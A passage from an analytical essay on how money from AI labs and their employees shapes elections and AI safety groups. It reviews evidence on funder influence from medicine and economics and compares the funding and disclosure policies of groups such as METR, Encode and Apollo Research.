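The first accusation is most convincing for transparency laws. A lab that already publishes its safety plans gives up very little when a law requires it to, and it may be able to tell voters and legislators that the problem is under control. The accusation is less convincing for the power to block a model, which could cost Anthropic a great deal, though Anthropic's October draft would have made that power hard to use.

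The Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter campaign-finance rules, objects to the spending regardless of what the donors want. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't name their donors. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of one industry buying influence, and compares them with cryptocurrency, oil and drug companies. The Center argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters, and calls for better disclosure and an end to unlimited election spending.

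That argument applies even to donors with the best motives, since an engineer who gives $1 million has far more influence than a voter who gives nothing. But the combined total from both sides can't show whether lab money is weakening or strengthening the rules, because it includes donations from people who spent millions trying to defeat each other's candidates.

The claim about rivals comes mainly from Anthropic's opponents. In October 2025, Trump adviser David Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics think Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its business. Jack Schlossberg, Bores's opponent in the primary, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026).

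Whether a rule hurts a competitor depends largely on the competitor's size. If obeying a safety law cost every covered company a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a lab with sales of $50 billion and 4% for one with sales of $500 million. OpenAI and Google could afford it as easily as Anthropic. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers below certain thresholds, so the smallest companies would pay nothing, and the burden would fall hardest on those that had just grown large enough to be covered.

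Anthropic's support for limits on Chinese competitors fits the charge better. Its July announcement called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Both would protect Anthropic's lead over Chinese labs. There are also national security arguments for both, so the commercial benefit doesn't prove that Anthropic supports them for profit.

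Anthropic answered both accusations when it announced its first donation. It said effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency laws should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. A spokesperson told Transformer that employees donate as private citizens. Bores told Fortune that his race was about "one ideology versus another" and that his supporters included teachers and progressive activists as well as technology workers.

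Some donors' stated reasons have little to do with competition. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in July, told Mission Local that he had supported Wiener partly because no law requires labs to tell the federal government when their systems break into other companies' computers. A law requiring such reports would expose failures at every lab.

The spending has had mixed results so far. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White counts the two industries together, so it is hard to tell from the figures how either AI network did alone. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also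 found that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to win races with their money. However, most of the races White counted were in safe seats, and a donor who helps a sure winner may still gain access to that person in office.

Investors' reactions to election results could help to test both versions of the charge. Anthropic's shares began trading after the midterms, so the midterms can't be used for this test. At the next election, researchers could compare how the shares move after candidates backed by Anthropic employees win and after they lose, allowing for changes in the rest of the market. If the shares consistently rose after wins, the employees would have been backing candidates who made them richer, whatever they intended. If the shares fell, the employees would have given up both their donations and some of the value of their shares.

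## Whether funders change what recipients say, and what protects against it

Any bias in lab donors' giving would do more harm if the groups they fund changed the questions they ask or the answers they publish to win or keep the money. Researchers in medicine and economics have looked for this effect in other fields, mostly where companies were the funders. There is much less evidence about AI safety groups.

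### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

The best-known evidence is a Cochrane review, a medical review that follows strict methods for finding and grading studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, the second ratio would mean that about 67% of sponsored studies did, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 76%.

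Sponsored studies were at least as rigorous as independent ones by the usual measures, and they were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who receives the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than those of independent studies did. An evaluator of AI models could likewise run excellent tests and still describe the results too favourably. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality, though, and the evidence on results as moderate.

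Some studies find no effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covered 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. This is weak counterevidence, because only 11 of the trials declared non-industry funding. Seven of those 11 (64%) reached a positive conclusion, against 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%). Industry-funded trials were therefore 1.26 times as likely to reach a positive conclusion, which is close to the Cochrane figures, so the sample was probably too small to show a significant difference.

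Drug companies have much more control over a trial than an Anthropic engineer has over a charity, and some run the trials themselves. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed. The medical figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a gift from an individual would change a safety group's conclusions. They are a better guide when the lab itself provides something a group needs, such as access to an unreleased model.

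### Which questions researchers ask

Sponsors can influence a field without changing anyone's conclusions by paying for research on some questions and not others. Lisa Bero, a health researcher at the University of Colorado, described a review of this at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). She and her colleagues found that sponsors' research agendas rarely matched public health needs.

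The review covered 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favoured work on things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed deliberate efforts to move whole fields towards topics that helped the companies in law and policy. The other ten asked researchers about their experience, and most knew that a sponsor could influence their priorities.

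For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% looked at lack of physical activity and 10% at highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so each project on it could be honest and useful, but the harm comes from other questions going unstudied for lack of money.

This evidence applies to individual donors better than the evidence from drug trials does. A donor can influence research just by choosing which topics to fund, because researchers who need a salary will notice which topics get funded. Lab staff know and value experiments on current models, so their donations could draw researchers into that work even if they don't want to influence any findings. But lab employees disagree with one another, whereas a company usually has one agenda. Richard Ngo's gifts went mostly to work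 quite unlike OpenAI's, and a few more donors like him could widen the field's agenda.

### Corporate gifts and comments on regulation

Economists have found signs that charitable gifts affect what nonprofits tell the government. American agencies must publish most proposed rules for public comment before making them final. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants by foundations tied to large American companies. Their sample included 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

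A company and a nonprofit may often comment on the same rules simply because they care about the same subjects, so Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time. A pair was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule when the company had given the nonprofit money in the previous year, and the pair's comments were also more alike than at other times. When a recent grantee commented alongside its donor, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor's comment.

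The researchers offer two explanations: nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or a company may find nonprofits that already agree with it on a particular rule and help them afford to comment. The second seems more likely for lab donors, since so many of them held their beliefs before they were rich. It is less sinister, but officials who don't know about the gift can still be misled into thinking that two independent groups have reached the same view.

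One case in the paper seems to fit the first explanation better. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an American association of children's dentists, supposedly with no strings attached. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, and around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear".

Most corporate charitable giving doesn't appear to be politically motivated. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3% of it may be. That amount was still 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees.

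Large companies employ lobbyists who watch for new rules every day, so they can time a grant to a particular decision. An engineer who recommends grants from a donor-advised fund is unlikely to do that, but a founder, who is closer to the company's lobbying, could. *Hall of Mirrors*, the best study of corporate charity, leaves out large gifts by executives, the kind Anthropic's founders have promised, because nobody could trace them. It suggests that the influence companies most wanted to hide might run through such channels.

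### Evidence from AI safety

Nobody has publicly documented a safety group that softened its criticism of a lab to please donors who work there, or that lost those donors' money after criticising the lab. Holly Elmore's complaint comes closest, but it concerns a funder that never supported her group. The absence of cases is weak evidence either way, because most lab-equity money hasn't arrived yet and a group that held back a report to keep a donor happy would have good reason not to mention it.

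A few people have described this pressure. Commenting on the EA Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, one effective altruist recalled talking to Sam Bankman-Fried. Even after FTX collapsed, the commenter was reluctant to insult him in case he became powerful again, and admitted that "sometimes that made me too cautious". Bankman-Fried didn't have to ask for that caution. If people were careful around a disgraced donor who had lost his fortune, they may well be more careful around Anthropic's founders, who have yet to give away most of their wealth.

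Another commenter on that post predicted that lab money could have the same effect. People might stop writing in favour of a pause to avoid irritating new donors. Advisers might stop recommending pause groups to any client, because a client who worked at a lab could object that money from one donor frees money from another. Even groups that never applied for lab money could then lose support.

Encode is the clearest counterexample, because it has taken gifts from lab employees and still criticised Anthropic's draft bill. But those donors want regulation, so the criticism was in line with what they funded Encode to do. A group publishing something its donors disliked would be stronger evidence of independence.

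Transformer has done that to some extent with its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Its March article on Anthropic's money reported Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests, and disclosed that Coefficient Giving provides most of Transformer's funding. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders have no say over which stories it writes or what it concludes. Many research groups are only now writing rules like these, which journalists have long had.

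Contracts are a more visible source of pressure than gifts. FAR.AI, a safety research group that also consults for AI companies, says on its page *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. It does sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models and often can't comment on what it found in them, but it refuses any agreement that would limit what it says about models the public can use.

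### Which gifts the groups accept

METR has tightened its rules as lab employees have become richer. In an early appeal for money in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from lab employees below the senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR also refused gifts from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" should cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

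Other groups have set different limits. The rules in the table come from their own pages, including Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), except for those in the last two rows, which rely on Transformer's account from March 2026.

| Group | Money or help from labs | Gifts from lab employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money but uses free access to models | Refuses all |
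| Encode | Refuses money from any corporation | Accepts rank-and-file staff, refuses executives |
| AVERI | Has offers of free model use | Has accepted non-executive staff; no donor supplies a majority |
| Epoch AI | Has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | States no limit on its funding page |
| FAR.AI | Caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% | States no rule on its transparency page |
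| Apollo Research | Charges market rates; refuses other grants from companies it evaluates | States no rule in its published norms |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from frontier developers | Refuses all |
| Center for AI Safety and MIRI | Not stated | No published policy |

A group that refuses lab employees' gifts can still depend on lab shares. METR's donation page mentions employees, but not outside investors or former employees who kept their stock. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer invested early in Anthropic, and Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds. If a lab employee gave to a pooled fund and its managers chose METR, it isn't obvious that the employee directed the gift.

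Free use of models also creates dependence on the labs. METR says it receives a significant amount, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A lab could withdraw this access much faster than hundreds of employees could change their giving. Refusing it would also be hard, because an evaluator can't do its job without access to the models.

Apollo's rules also bar staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation of that company. Epoch AI, by contrast, invests part of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks, which it argues would rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a reasonable way to plan a budget, but it gives a group that measures AI progress a small financial stake in that progress.

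Recipients with strict funding rules can still attract suspicion. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from frontier labs or their staff. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* drew attention to the nonprofits that fund Tarbell, including Coefficient Giving, and to the fellows Tarbell had placed at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. A group that turns down one side's money usually has to take more from other funders who have their own views.

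The Tarbell Center has also shown that it will give money back. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had worked with Bankman-Fried and was convicted of fraud. The sum was small, and the dispute did not involve a lab.

### Anthropic's search for independent reviewers

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it aims to have "credible, independent external parties" review its risk reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Karnofsky has said that the company's employees could be a major source of donations for nonprofits that might act as reviewers.

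A nonprofit that got half its budget from those employees would probably meet the rule as written. But a harsh review could upset its donors. Even if it didn't, their charitable funds would shrink if the review lowered the share price.

Anthropic could read "financial interest" broadly enough to rule out such a group, but it might then struggle to find reviewers. Few people can follow a lab's arguments about how it trained a model, and Barnes explains that METR has to compete with the labs' salaries to hire them. Lab employees are among the people most willing to fund that hiring. METR avoids the problem by refusing their gifts, but it then has to raise the money elsewhere. METR has already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, according to AI Today's *Source record*.

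A company that picks its own reviewers may also avoid harsh ones. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that the trust that elects most of its board can request an outside review and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. This makes it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer, but it doesn't change who pays the reviewer's staff for the rest of the year. Anthropic could partly address this by requiring each reviewer to state what share of its income came from Anthropic's staff.

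### Disclosure

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a group's work. Bertrand and colleagues worry that an official may count a company and its grantee as two independent voices. The official would count them differently if the gift were public. Disclosure does little about the choice of research topics, because a list of donors doesn't show which projects went unfunded.

Naming donors publicly can also cost a group money. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says that much of the money available to it is offered only if the donor can stay publicly anonymous. Its director thinks a donor who works at an AI company might fear retaliation from their employer. The group therefore learns who its donors are without telling the public. It asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money came from and whether they have major financial interests in AI. Its board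 then decides whether to accept the donation, and outsiders have to trust the board's judgment.

Donor-advised funds can hide a donor's identity even when the recipient reports its gifts carefully. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the cash gifts that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has received since it became independent. One 2025 entry, for $50,000, names only Schwab Charitable, which sponsors such funds. Donors can choose to be named, and Epoch AI lists Jaan Tallinn and two others beside gifts from their donor-advised funds.

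One of the EA Forum commenters suggested that, as a compromise, groups could publish the share of their budget that comes from people who work at frontier labs or hold much of their wealth in AI companies. This would show readers how dependent a group was on these donors without requiring it to name any employee. But groups would have to ask their donors about their wealth and couldn't easily check the answers.

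### Caps and longer grants

A cap on one source's share of the budget limits how much a group can lose by offending that source. Suppose a reviewer has a budget of $10 million, of which $4 million comes from Anthropic's staff. If it adopts a 10% cap and finds no new donors, it can keep only $667,000 of the staff money, because its other $6 million must make up at least 90% of the total. Its budget would then fall to $6.67 million, a guaranteed loss of $3.33 million to avoid a possible loss of $4 million.

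A cap is therefore practical only for a group that has other donors, and many safety groups don't. MATS lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. If MATS had capped their combined share at half of its budget and found no other money, it could have accepted only about $880,000 from them. A few million dollars from Anthropic's staff might make a group like that more independent.

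A limit on funding from any single source also protects less if it counts each lab employee separately. AVERI says that no donor supplies a majority of its funding, but that would be true even if all its money came from a hundred Anthropic employees giving 1% each. Those donors would own the same stock and hear the same news at work. Barnes's old limit for METR was better in this respect because it counted lab employees together.

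Evidence from medicine hints that mixed funding reduces funders' influence on results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and others. But companies may prefer to pay the full cost of trials for the drugs they are surest about, so mixed funding may not have caused the difference.

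Longer grants address the same fear of losing funding. The commenter who proposed publishing budget shares also suggested giving sensitive groups several years of funding in advance, or agreements that give them independent protection if a donor doesn't renew. A reviewer with three years of salaries in the bank can publish a harsh report this year. But the donor can no longer stop paying for bad work, and the pressure returns as the money runs out.

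### Pooled funds with independent grantmakers

In a pooled fund, many donors pay in and other people choose the grants. The recipient may not know whose money it has, so it has no particular donor to please. Pooled funds also suit busy lab staff, many of whom would rather trust a fund manager than hear pitches from hundreds of charities.

Donors who give through funds lose the chance to use what they know from work and, more importantly, hand power to the fund managers. Effective altruists have complained that the existing funds share similar views and leave decisions to a few dozen people. Managers also have to keep their donors, so they may avoid grants that would drive lab staff away. PauseAI UK treats a recommendation from a major donor adviser much as it treats a gift from the donor, reasoning that the adviser may have just as much influence.

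A fund's founders can also limit its independence by deciding what it is for. The labs' AI Safety Fund had an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, an advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and experienced grantmakers was to support its work. But the Forum had already decided that the fund would mainly support evaluations and ways of attacking models to find their flaws, so even independent managers had little room to fund a study of how to halt AI training.

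A better pool for lab donors would have a broad purpose and managers who own no lab shares and serve terms long enough that donors couldn't remove them after one unpopular grant. Donors who disliked the pool's choices could still stop paying in, which would leave less money for everyone it funds.

### Selling the shares first

Once donors sell their lab shares, their charitable budget no longer falls when a law or a critical report hurts the company. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, but their charitable budget still depends on Anthropic's value unless the nonprofit sells the stock.

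An employee who sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing could owe $238,000 at the top federal rate on long-term gains, plus any state tax, and might lose the company's match. An employee who instead gives the shares to a donor-advised fund before any sale avoids the tax, and the fund can sell them before the employee recommends any grants. For now, the lock-up is the main obstacle for most Anthropic staff.

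Donors who sell early may also miss a rise in the share price. The founders' pledge roughly tripled in value between February and November 2026, so a sale in February would have cost charities around $74 billion. Some donors may prefer to keep their shares for the reason Epoch AI gives for its own investments: if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise just when safety work is most urgent. But a law slowing AI down would reduce the danger and also shrink these donors' budget, so keeping the shares leaves them with the conflict of interest they started with.

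Selling shares inside a charitable fund doesn't affect the shares donors keep for themselves, their salaries or their friendships. Zarkesh's account of his time at Anthropic suggests that surroundings can distort a person's judgement as much as owning stock does.

### Public money

Government funding offers some protection because lab employees can't withdraw it. METR receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. If governments paid for most evaluations, Anthropic would have less trouble finding reviewers who didn't depend on its staff for money.

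But governments also have their own interests. They may want their country's AI companies to win, and a new administration can cancel a programme. They sometimes restrict publication too. Epoch AI tries to work only on projects it can release, but it lists exceptions, such as government consulting on sensitive topics. Encode refuses money from foreign governments.

Public programmes can also include money from AI labs, as the Alignment Project does. Anthropic and OpenAI have less control over the project's grants than over their own, but they could still decline to fund the next round. Using only taxpayers' money would avoid that problem, but it would do little for campaign groups such as PauseAI US.
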